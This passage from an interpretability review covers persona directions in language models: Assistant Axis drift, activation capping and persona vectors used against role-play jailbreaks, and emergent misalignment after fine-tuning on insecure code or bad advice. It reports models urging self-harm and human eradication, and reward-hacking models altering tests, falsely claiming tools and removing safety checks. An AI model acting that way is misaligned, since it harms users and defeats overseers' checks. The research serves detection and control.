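To see how the persona changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other language models play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They then averaged the activations at each turn and took the dot product with the Assistant Axis.

Coding conversations stayed close to the default, and writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. Conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved much further from it. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users.

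The latest message affects the model's position on the axis more than its previous position does, so the movement is less gradual than "drift" suggests. Lu and colleagues converted each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used those numbers to predict the position of the next response. They explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous response. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near its default, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away. In one conversation, the user began with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, that made Qwen play a dealer in insider information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the activations returned to the normal range, and Qwen refused a request about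 fake passports in half of the reruns.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that coding can change a model's manner too, at least over much longer sessions. They took real sessions with coding agents, one of them 1,242 turns long, and copied each at several points so that they could ask an unrelated personal question without affecting the original. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it fitted the usual assistant persona. They tested one session on 23 models, and 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after it than after meaningless text of the same length. A model that would normally deny having preferences might now name Python as its favourite programming language.

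This decline often appeared by the first measured point and did not grow steadily, which is also evidence against a slow drift. But answers to the same question varied with what came before it, so the latest message can't be the only influence. The two studies measured different things. Ding and colleagues recorded no activations, so their result does not show that coding agents move along the Assistant Axis. Nor does it show that the agents become dangerous, since naming a favourite language is harmless.

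To test the link with harm directly, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten questions to make 2,750 conversation openings, and followed each opening with 440 different harmful requests, one at a time. Openings further from the assistant end led to harmful answers more often. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52 in size, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while the results for openings far from that end depended on the character. For example, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

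The axis therefore only partly passes the prediction test. A position near the default is a fairly good sign that the model will behave safely, but a distant position is a weak sign of danger. Lu and colleagues also did not check whether the axis predicts behavior better than the text alone. Since user messages predict more than half of the variation in position, a monitor that reads only those messages might give much of the same warning.

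### Holding the persona in place

To test control, Lu and colleagues steered the models both towards and away from the assistant persona. Steering away made them more likely to claim another identity. For example, Qwen, told to act as an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues also used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. These succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant made harmful answers significantly less common. The models often still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

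They then used activation capping with only a lower threshold on activations along the axis, and had to apply it at several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

The threshold was chosen from the positions of 912,000 earlier responses, and the 25th percentile worked best. This is roughly the default assistant's average position, so capping affects ordinary responses as well as extreme ones. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the threshold.

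With these settings, harmful answers to the jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60%, and scores did not drop on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. If the jailbreaks succeed without capping as often as they did in the steering experiment, they would still work about 26% to 35% of the time with it. The results may also be slightly optimistic, because Lu and colleagues used these same measures to choose the layers and threshold and report no separate test set. Capping along the first principal component prevented fewer harmful answers.

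The researchers also replayed conversations in which a model had behaved badly. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model encouraged the belief, while the capped model responded more cautiously. In another, Llama recognised signs of serious distress when capped that it had missed when uncapped. But the user's messages stayed the same in each replay, so we don't know how a person would have reacted to the changed answers.

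No other team appears to have repeated the capping experiment, but Yoo and colleagues repeated the steering experiment in nine languages with a different jailbreak. Across these languages, Qwen gave useful help with 51.1% of harmful requests when unsteered, 22.9% when steered towards the assistant and 57.7% when steered away from it. This is good evidence that the direction matters, because steering that merely garbled the text would have lowered the rate both ways.

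The English axis steered the model almost as well as each language's own axis. When steering away from the assistant, the own-language axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. Control can therefore transfer between languages even when their axes differ considerably, but the thresholds do not transfer. In all 30 other languages, the model's default position was below the English threshold, so an English cap would change its ordinary activations.

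The axis thus passes the control test for persona-based jailbreaks, though the best evidence on side effects comes from tests in English on two models. Of the two, only Qwen was trained to reason at length, and the researchers switched its reasoning mode off. Lu and colleagues consider it unlikely that a single linear direction captures the whole assistant persona.

### Vectors for single traits

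A developer may want to control one trait without changing the whole persona. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced an automated way to find a direction for a single trait. Given a short description of the trait, a language model writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as "be impolite" and "remain polite", and questions that might bring out the trait. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge scores the answers. The persona vector is then the difference of means between responses that show the trait and those that do not, as *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes it.

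*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found that these vectors predict and control the personality changes produced by narrow fine-tuning. If such predictions are reliable, developers could detect an unwanted personality change from a model's activations before users encounter it.

Zeng and colleagues tested how widely the method works, with 53 traits in two models. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if the vector could increase it, and intractable if the method failed:

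| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 6 |

All nine traits for agents, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models, meaning that they already scored at least 70 out of 100. They may still have a controllable direction, because Zeng and colleagues only tried to strengthen traits, and these had little room to rise. Steering against them would be a better test. The trait "evil" was intractable in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to produce the examples needed for extraction. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model still worked, so a failed extraction doesn't prove that the direction is absent.

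Persona vectors can also interfere with one another, unlike the modes of two masses on springs. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In some pairs of steerable traits, the two traits weakened each other, but this did not happen in any pair that included a natural trait.

*Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that the same persona can be safe when a prompt creates it and dangerous when steering does, or the reverse. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards conscientiousness pushed activations away from the refusal direction, even though Lu and colleagues associate that trait with the assistant. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), an early-stage study of strategic games, found that what a steered model said could differ from how it played. Most of the evidence for persona vectors comes from scores for written answers, which would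 not reveal such a difference.

### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a sycophancy of 5 and the added vector provides 3. The weights then need to learn only the remaining 2, and the model should show only that amount once developers remove the vector.

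Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this with data that teaches either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Ordinary fine-tuning raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the trait scores after the strongest preventative steering, and the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the model answered:

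| Model and trait | Trait score, steered | Harmful requests answered, unsteered | Harmful requests answered, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

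Preventative steering weakened the traits but never removed them, and in Llama it barely reduced hallucination. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, which supports the earlier claim that it preserves general knowledge. But the hallucination vector affected refusals far more than it affected hallucination, so it does not isolate that trait.

Here the side effect mostly improved safety. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had itself damaged the models' refusals and that steering partly prevented this. With sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results on whether steering helped. For Qwen 14B, results on HarmBench did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the drops of 39 to 85 points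 with hallucination probably are not. These vectors only partly pass the control test when developers use them in training, because they change the intended trait less than expected and can change refusals much more.

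## Is broad misbehaviour after narrow training carried by one shared mode?

In the preventative steering experiments, data that taught models to make up facts also seems to have damaged their refusals. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported a more extreme case of such spillover after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a hidden security flaw. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers, in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

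Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means only that nobody trained the model for the broad behaviour. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The implied intent behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself.

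Broad misbehaviour after narrow training is a good test for collective modes because fine-tuning on one subject slightly changes many weights, and behaviour then changes on many subjects. If one mode carries the change, a single direction should predict and control harmful answers on all these subjects, and in models fine-tuned on different data. If fine-tuning makes many unrelated changes, no such direction should exist.

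### How researchers score it

The standard test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, a threshold that excludes garbled text.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on the eight questions they had selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Different studies also use different judges, so their rates are not directly comparable, and most of the evidence below comes from comparisons within a study.

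### One direction is enough to cause it

Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces emergent misalignment. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a model with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent.

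Turner and colleagues could even produce the effect with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, which is the smallest possible form of LoRA fine-tuning. The original matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts only two lists of numbers, a and b:

output = Wx + (a · x) b

The adapter measures how much of direction a the input x contains, and adds that amount of direction b to the output. Fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour only through this one number per token, which later layers turn into harmful answers on many subjects. So a single mode can be enough to produce broad misbehaviour. But the adapter restricts training to one mode, so the result does not show that ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every matrix, also relies on one.

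Turner and colleagues also reported an abrupt change during training, in which the adapter's direction rotates sharply as misaligned behaviour appears. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this rotation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while they trained it on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. At each step they compared the adapter's vector v with its values five steps earlier and later:

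cos(v_earlier − v, v_later − v)

The measure is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it goes back the way it came. It spiked around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later two. Rao and colleagues conclude that the rotation does not consistently track misaligned behaviour. This makes the rotation a weaker warning sign but does not rule out a single mode. The adapter may already have pointed in a useful direction by the later phases, so training only needed to strengthen or weaken it.

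### Comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, studied less restricted fine-tuning. They first showed that insecure code is not special. Incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused broad misalignment in GPT-4o, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than absurd ones. To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text:

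1. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and calculate how much the average activity of each latent rises.
2. Keep about 1,000 latents with large rises, averaged over nine misaligned models.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o along each of these, at a strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment.
4. Steer the misaligned models in the opposite direction along these ten, and check that misalignment falls.

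The strongest of the ten is a latent that Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona". In pre-training text it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Steering GPT-4o along it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones for every fine-tuning subject the researchers examined. Several of the other nine latents activate on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

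Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many characters during pre-training. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters that would plausibly give it, because this makes the training answers more probable. This also strengthens those characters' other traits. Their reinforcement learning experiments support this explanation. Rewarding bad answers also caused broad misalignment, even though the model received only a score for each answer. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the model probably already represented these characters before this training. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

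The ten latents' success at steering is partly a result of how Wang and colleagues chose them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered smaller open models along latents chosen for their descriptions, such as jailbreak personas and manipulation, and along 50 random latents per model whose activity had also risen a lot. In the three models they compared, the average misalignment rate was 2.2% to 4.6% with the chosen latents and 0.06% to 0.20% with the random ones. So a large rise in activity is not enough to make a latent cause misalignment.

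### Early warning, reward hacking and realignment

If a direction carries misalignment, its activity might rise before harmful answers appear. Wang and colleagues tested this by training models on different mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona latent was clearly more active when 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A developer monitoring this latent could have noticed the bad data earlier than one relying on the standard questions.

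Experiments on reward hacking show the limits of such a warning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that cheat, for example by altering the tests meant to check them, and also studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Neither model gave misaligned answers on the main test, but both were more likely to claim they had used tools they did not have and to remove safety checks when this helped them reach a goal. The toxic persona latent was more active in the fine-tuned GPT-4o than in a comparison model that did not cheat, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

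The latent therefore helped detect a problem that the standard questions missed, but not identify it. Steering along it did not increase false claims about tools, whereas steering along a different latent, which responds to conversations in which someone lies, did. Deception after reward hacking thus seems to depend on something besides the toxic persona.

Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse in GPT-4o. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, 0.1% of answers were misaligned. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were. Wang and colleagues give the number of examples needed as both 120 and 200. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This would make sense if the broad behaviour depends on a persona that any good examples can weaken, while the narrow skill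 of writing flawed code is stored separately.

Rao and colleagues caution that rapid realignment may depend on the length of the training answers. In their experiments, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign the model so thoroughly that a second round of bad advice had little effect, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a second round of bad advice could misalign the model again. They used a different model and dataset, but their results show that a fair test of realignment should control for answer length.

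### Where do persona features come from?

If fine-tuning strengthens characters the model already knows, the relevant latents should respond to recognisable kinds of pre-training text. Vetter and colleagues found latents in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, then looked for such text. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they compared models fine-tuned on bad advice with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, to exclude changes caused only by the subject. They selected about 30 latents per model, and steering along roughly one in five of these caused misalignment.

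The strongest direction was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B. Steering along it alone made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Some of the steered model's answers included a disclaimer that the suggestions were hypothetical, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean the steered model is more dangerous.

The models' pre-training data is not public, so Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents from an open collection by each latent's average activity. The highest-ranked documents for several latents concern villains, domination and manipulation. Latents for sarcasm respond to ironic or mocking texts on many subjects. GPT-4o has similar sarcasm latents, although the models and autoencoders differ.

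A high ranking does not show that such documents taught the model the latent, so Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on them. In 21 of 23 cases the matching latent became more active, but this did not produce coherent misalignment. Even after another model had cleaned up the documents and turned them into answers to prompts, the misalignment rate stayed below 5%, and the highest rates came with many incoherent answers. They then had a language model write new prompts and answers based on the same documents:

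| Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, reformatted | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New pairs based on the same documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New pairs based on random documents | 4.0% | similar |

The comparison with random documents suggests that much of the effect comes from content, and the comparison with reformatted documents suggests that form also matters. A web page about a villain describes the character without linking it to the model's role as an assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest that synthetic answers may create this link, but they cannot yet separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of using model-written text.

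### Do different fine-tuned models share a direction?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared models fine-tuned on different data by taking, for each model, the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the resulting directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Steering an aligned model along one of these directions made it misaligned, and projecting that direction out of other misaligned models made them more aligned.

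A cosine of 0.8 is very high, but vectors that similar can still differ. Suppose each model's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 0.5, with the shared part and both individual parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between the two vectors is then 1/1.25, or 0.8. Projecting one model's direction out of the other's vector removes a component 80% as long as that vector and leaves a remainder 60% as long, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Incomplete suppression is therefore compatible with a strong shared mode.

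Nadaf looked for the shared part in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. He had the model read identical answers after two prompts that described the same speaker as either reckless or careful, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, he kept the four directions that captured most of these differences. The average squared cosine overlap between the resulting subspaces was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

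Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing them from the activations at every step of fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5%. The result was the same after Nadaf removed the directions' considerable overlap with the Assistant Axis, so it did not depend on that overlap.

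However, the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained to give, and Nadaf's measure of this learning fell from 0.90 to zero. The intervention may have prevented broad misalignment simply by stopping the model from playing any bad character. When he removed the same directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or the later intervention may be weaker.

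Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the same attention heads write the shared direction in different fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the three kinds of advice from Turner and colleagues. For each head, they patched its output from the fine-tuned model into the original one and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance that even one of the 368 heads would do this is less than 1 in 1,000.

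They then replaced the top five heads' outputs in each fine-tuned model with those of the original model, and compared the effect with that of random heads from the same layers:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, intact | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

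The heads clearly contribute to the behaviour, since the answers did not become less coherent. But the medical model kept more than half of its misalignment. This fits a separate measurement in which the five medical heads together produced only about 22% of the shift towards the misaligned direction, compared with about 48% and 52% for the other two models.

The rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Haseeb and Tahir also report no ranking of heads for a model fine-tuned on good advice, so some of the shared heads might rank highly after any fine-tuning of this kind. All three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical model, so any difference in content or style between the good and bad answers would appear in all of them. Haseeb and Tahir accept that the direction may encode such differences, and they use it to find heads rather than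 to measure misalignment.

### The case against a single direction

Medical, financial and sports advice have more in common than bad intentions, because all three datasets consist of people asking for advice and receiving it. Li and colleagues argue that this shared format explains much of the similarity. They extracted directions in the same way as Soligo and colleagues, but included models trained on insecure code and on advice that they had rewritten as code. For instance, they turned a false claim about who may donate blood into a function that returns the wrong answer. They also used data that expresses unusual aesthetic preferences, which other researchers had found to cause misalignment:

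| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

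The direction therefore depends on the form of the training data even when the content stays the same. This limits how far the other results apply, because Haseeb and Tahir's three models were all trained on advice, as were the three fine-tuned models in which Nadaf found closely matching shifts (a similarity of 0.90). Nadaf's directions from the original model also covered code, though.

Li and colleagues also tried removing each direction from the medical model. Removing its own direction reduced misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction increased it to 15.28%. Removing a direction unrelated to the medical model's behaviour should have changed little. The increase shows that the two directions are not interchangeable, but Li and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, so it could come from general damage to the model's safeguards.

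Style could also explain part of the low similarity. A model trained on insecure code often answers ordinary questions with code, and judges usually do not count this as misaligned. The average difference between its misaligned and aligned answers may therefore partly reflect the difference between prose and code, which would hide a shared component. Extracting the direction only from prose answers could test this.

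A second argument is that the misalignment depends on how close a question is to the training data. Li and colleagues measured this closeness for 822 questions, using the original model's activations, and found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to the closer ones. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, and was near zero before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning predict how aligned a model's answers will be afterwards.

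Li and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply give the model an evil persona. When they told four models to act evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, but it was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, which is about as strong as after fine-tuning. The main correlation of −0.73 also looks stronger than it would for single questions, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over up to 20 questions at a time and chose the best layer for each model.

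More importantly, a single mode could produce the same pattern. The rank-1 adapter always adds the same direction b, but scales it by a · x, which depends on the input x. If training makes a resemble the training questions, the adapter will add more of b on similar questions, and the answers will be worse. The results on distance are therefore evidence against a persona that is equally strong in every conversation, but not against a shared direction whose strength varies with the input.

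### Steering without fine-tuning

If a direction in a fine-tuned model's activations carries the misalignment, adding it to the original model should make that model misaligned too. Cao, Lou and colleagues tested this in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They computed a vector by averaging the difference in activations between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the original model as both read the same coding requests, then added it to the original model at a few layers. In all six models they tested, including Qwen3.5-27B, the steered model gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned one. A vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code did not have a comparable effect.

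These results may reflect weaker refusals more than emergent misalignment in the original sense. Cao and colleagues used StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, two sets of requests for help with harmful acts, whereas Betley and colleagues asked innocent questions. Rao and colleagues also tried StrongREJECT on their misaligned models, found no strong effect, and concluded that emergent misalignment mostly concerns harmful answers to harmless questions. The direction that makes a model comply with harmful requests may therefore differ from the one that makes it give such answers.

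As with other traits, moderate steering had the strongest effect. In Qwen3.5-27B, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37.4% at strength 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. At strength 5, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent, so the zero reflects a loss of coherence rather than safer behaviour.

Steering layers 22 to 25 had the largest effect, while steering only layers 24 and 25 had almost none. Cao and colleagues infer that later layers cannot induce misalignment. However, layers 24 and 25 are still in the first half of the 64-layer model, and steering two layers instead of four also applies less steering in total.

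Finally, they projected the steering vectors onto lower-dimensional spaces. The effect grew quickly with the first four dimensions and levelled off at about ten. This shows that a small part of activation space contains most of the effect. It does not show how many modes that part contains, because the number of dimensions needed depends on the coordinates. For example, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) is one direction, but rebuilding it one coordinate at a time takes four steps.

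### One mode or several?

The ten latents found in GPT-4o do not establish how many modes there are either, because a sparse autoencoder can divide one pattern among several latents. Wang and colleagues found that the ten directions were more similar to one another than random latents are, though not identical. The latents' different effects are stronger evidence for several modes. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did increase factual errors. In Gemma 2, Vetter and colleagues found that three strong latents produced different kinds of misaligned answers to the same prompt: fantasies of world domination, lectures on how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation.

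In Wang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned models misbehaved differently depending on their training data. Those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. No model's mixture of behaviours matched the effect of any one latent. The latents that caused the most misalignment were also not always the best at suppressing it. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, steering against the strongest latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to realign models across subjects, although some other latents reduced misalignment to about 1%.

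The evidence therefore best supports the view that models fine-tuned on bad advice share a strong direction, and that each dataset adds its own components. Models fine-tuned on insecure code may share part of this direction, since the toxic persona latent was also more active in GPT-4o after training on code. However, Li and colleagues' results show that a direction from advice cannot simply replace one from code.

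The usual scoring makes a single mode look more likely than it is. Most of these studies ask a judge whether each answer is misaligned in general and report a single rate, so very different failures get the same label. A direction calculated from these labels averages over the differences, much as the Assistant Axis averages over many roles. Two models' directions may therefore be similar partly because the same definition of misalignment was used to judge both models.

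Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, EMERGE, uses 3,202 test items to score eight behaviours separately, each with its own rules. The behaviours include deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans. The benchmark leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning data and measures changes from the original model. Across eight models and thirteen datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could have very different rates of individual behaviours. Researchers could remove a supposedly shared direction and repeat the test. All the behaviours that had increased should then decrease if one mode carries them, whereas some should stay unchanged if they have separate modes.

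## When does a collective description fail to predict behaviour?

Two models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways. Similarly, two very different internal states can contain the same amount of a mode. A description in terms of modes predicts behaviour only if such differences do not matter:

if V(h₁) = V(h₂), then |B(h₁) − B(h₂)| ≤ δ

Here h₁ and h₂ are any two internal states from a stated range, and V is the summary, made up of one or more numbers. B is the behaviour, expressed as a number such as the probability of a particular answer, and δ is the largest acceptable error.

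Suppose a state consists of two numbers, x and y, the behaviour is x times y, and the summary is x + y. The states (1, 1) and (2, 0) both have the summary 2, but the behaviour is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A prediction based only on the sum must be the same for both states, so it will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, however much data is used to fit it.

Yet the sum can look like an excellent summary. If s is the sum and d is the difference x − y, then

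xy = (s² − d²)/4

If x and y never differ by more than 0.2 in the data, ignoring the difference d causes an error of at most 0.01. The sum alone then passes every test on similar data, but fails when a new kind of prompt or further training makes x and y differ by much more. Adding d to the summary removes the error, but the summary is then no shorter than x and y. The sum and the difference are also the two modes of the masses on springs, where each mode is enough to predict its own motion, whereas this behaviour depends on both.

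### Measuring the defect

A summary may also have to predict its own future, for example if a developer wants to know how a persona will change over a conversation. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, a new preprint dated 24 November 2026, gives a condition for this. One can let the full system take a step and then summarise the result, or summarise the current state and apply a simpler rule to the summary. The description is closed if both routes always give the same answer. If they don't, the largest gap between them is the closure defect:

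defect = largest distance between (summary of the next state) and (simple rule applied to the current summary)

Suppose each step replaces (x, y) with (xy, y). The states (1, 1) and (2, 0) both have sum 2. After one step, (1, 1) is unchanged and its sum is still 2, while (2, 0) becomes (0, 0), whose sum is 0. A rule that uses only the current sum must predict the same next sum for both states, so the defect is at least 1.

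The preprint calls a description approximately closed if the defect stays within a tolerance fixed in advance. This is stricter than limiting the average error, because the description fails if the defect exceeds the tolerance in even one state. But the result depends on which states the test includes, and nobody can check every activation a language model might produce.

A summary can also have a small closure defect and still be useless. For example, a summary that gives every state the same value predicts its own future perfectly. In discussing causal measures of emergence, the preprint therefore also requires the summary to predict the detailed state well enough to substitute for it. Monitoring a model would only require the summary to include the behaviour of interest. The preprint's two numerical examples are polygons and networks of connected nodes, so they do not show how large the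 defects of modes in language models are.

### Curves and circles

Sometimes a single number describes a state, but a dot product with a fixed direction cannot measure that number. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an article by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small network that the company's researchers trained on a simulation of a car in a valley. The network predicts the next image from the car's current state and a push to the left or right. Its activations for different car positions lie along a curve, and neighbouring points on the curve correspond to neighbouring positions of the car.

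When the researchers moved an activation along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. Moving the activation in a straight line between two valid states garbled the image along the way, apparently because the line crossed regions of activation space that the network cannot handle. Some lines also crossed another part of the curve, and the car suddenly appeared at the position corresponding to that part.

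Suppose the car's positions correspond to the points (cos θ, sin θ) on a half circle, with θ from 0° to 180°. The two ends are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0, 0), which is at distance 1 from every valid state, while the midpoint of the curve is (0, 1). A steering vector equal to the difference between the two ends follows the straight line, which may be another reason why steering vectors are unreliable.

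Other features need more than one dimension. Goodfire cites Engels and colleagues (2024), among others, for evidence that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Suppose January is at 0° on a circle of radius 1 and each month is 30° further on. Along the direction that points to January, March and November both have a dot product of 0.5, because each is 60° away. A slightly tilted direction would give all twelve months different values, but not in calendar order, so adding a fixed amount along it would not move the month forward. Two coordinates can represent the months in order, but they are not independent features, because if one of them is 1, the other has to be 0.

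Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into straight directions, can make a curved pattern hard to recognise. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The article lists 23 latents that together reconstruct this curve. Their automatic labels include words that begin with "Hor", statistical correlation and the names of parties in legal opinions. None is about rhyme, so the latents look like unrelated features instead of parts of one curve.

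These examples are evidence against fixed directions but not against compact descriptions, since the car's position is still a single number. It is less clear how often this difference matters. The steering demonstration used a small network in a simulated world, and the article gives no success rates for either method. Goodfire also acknowledges that straight directions work surprisingly well in many cases.

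### Prediction without causation

The opposite problem occurs when a direction predicts behaviour perfectly but has no influence on it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a tiny network in which this happens. Its input is one number x, and it has three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

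Unit 1 always equals the output, so a probe on it would predict the output perfectly, but nothing reads this unit, so changing it has no effect. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input, although it would affect the output if something activated it. Only unit 3 carries the signal to the output.

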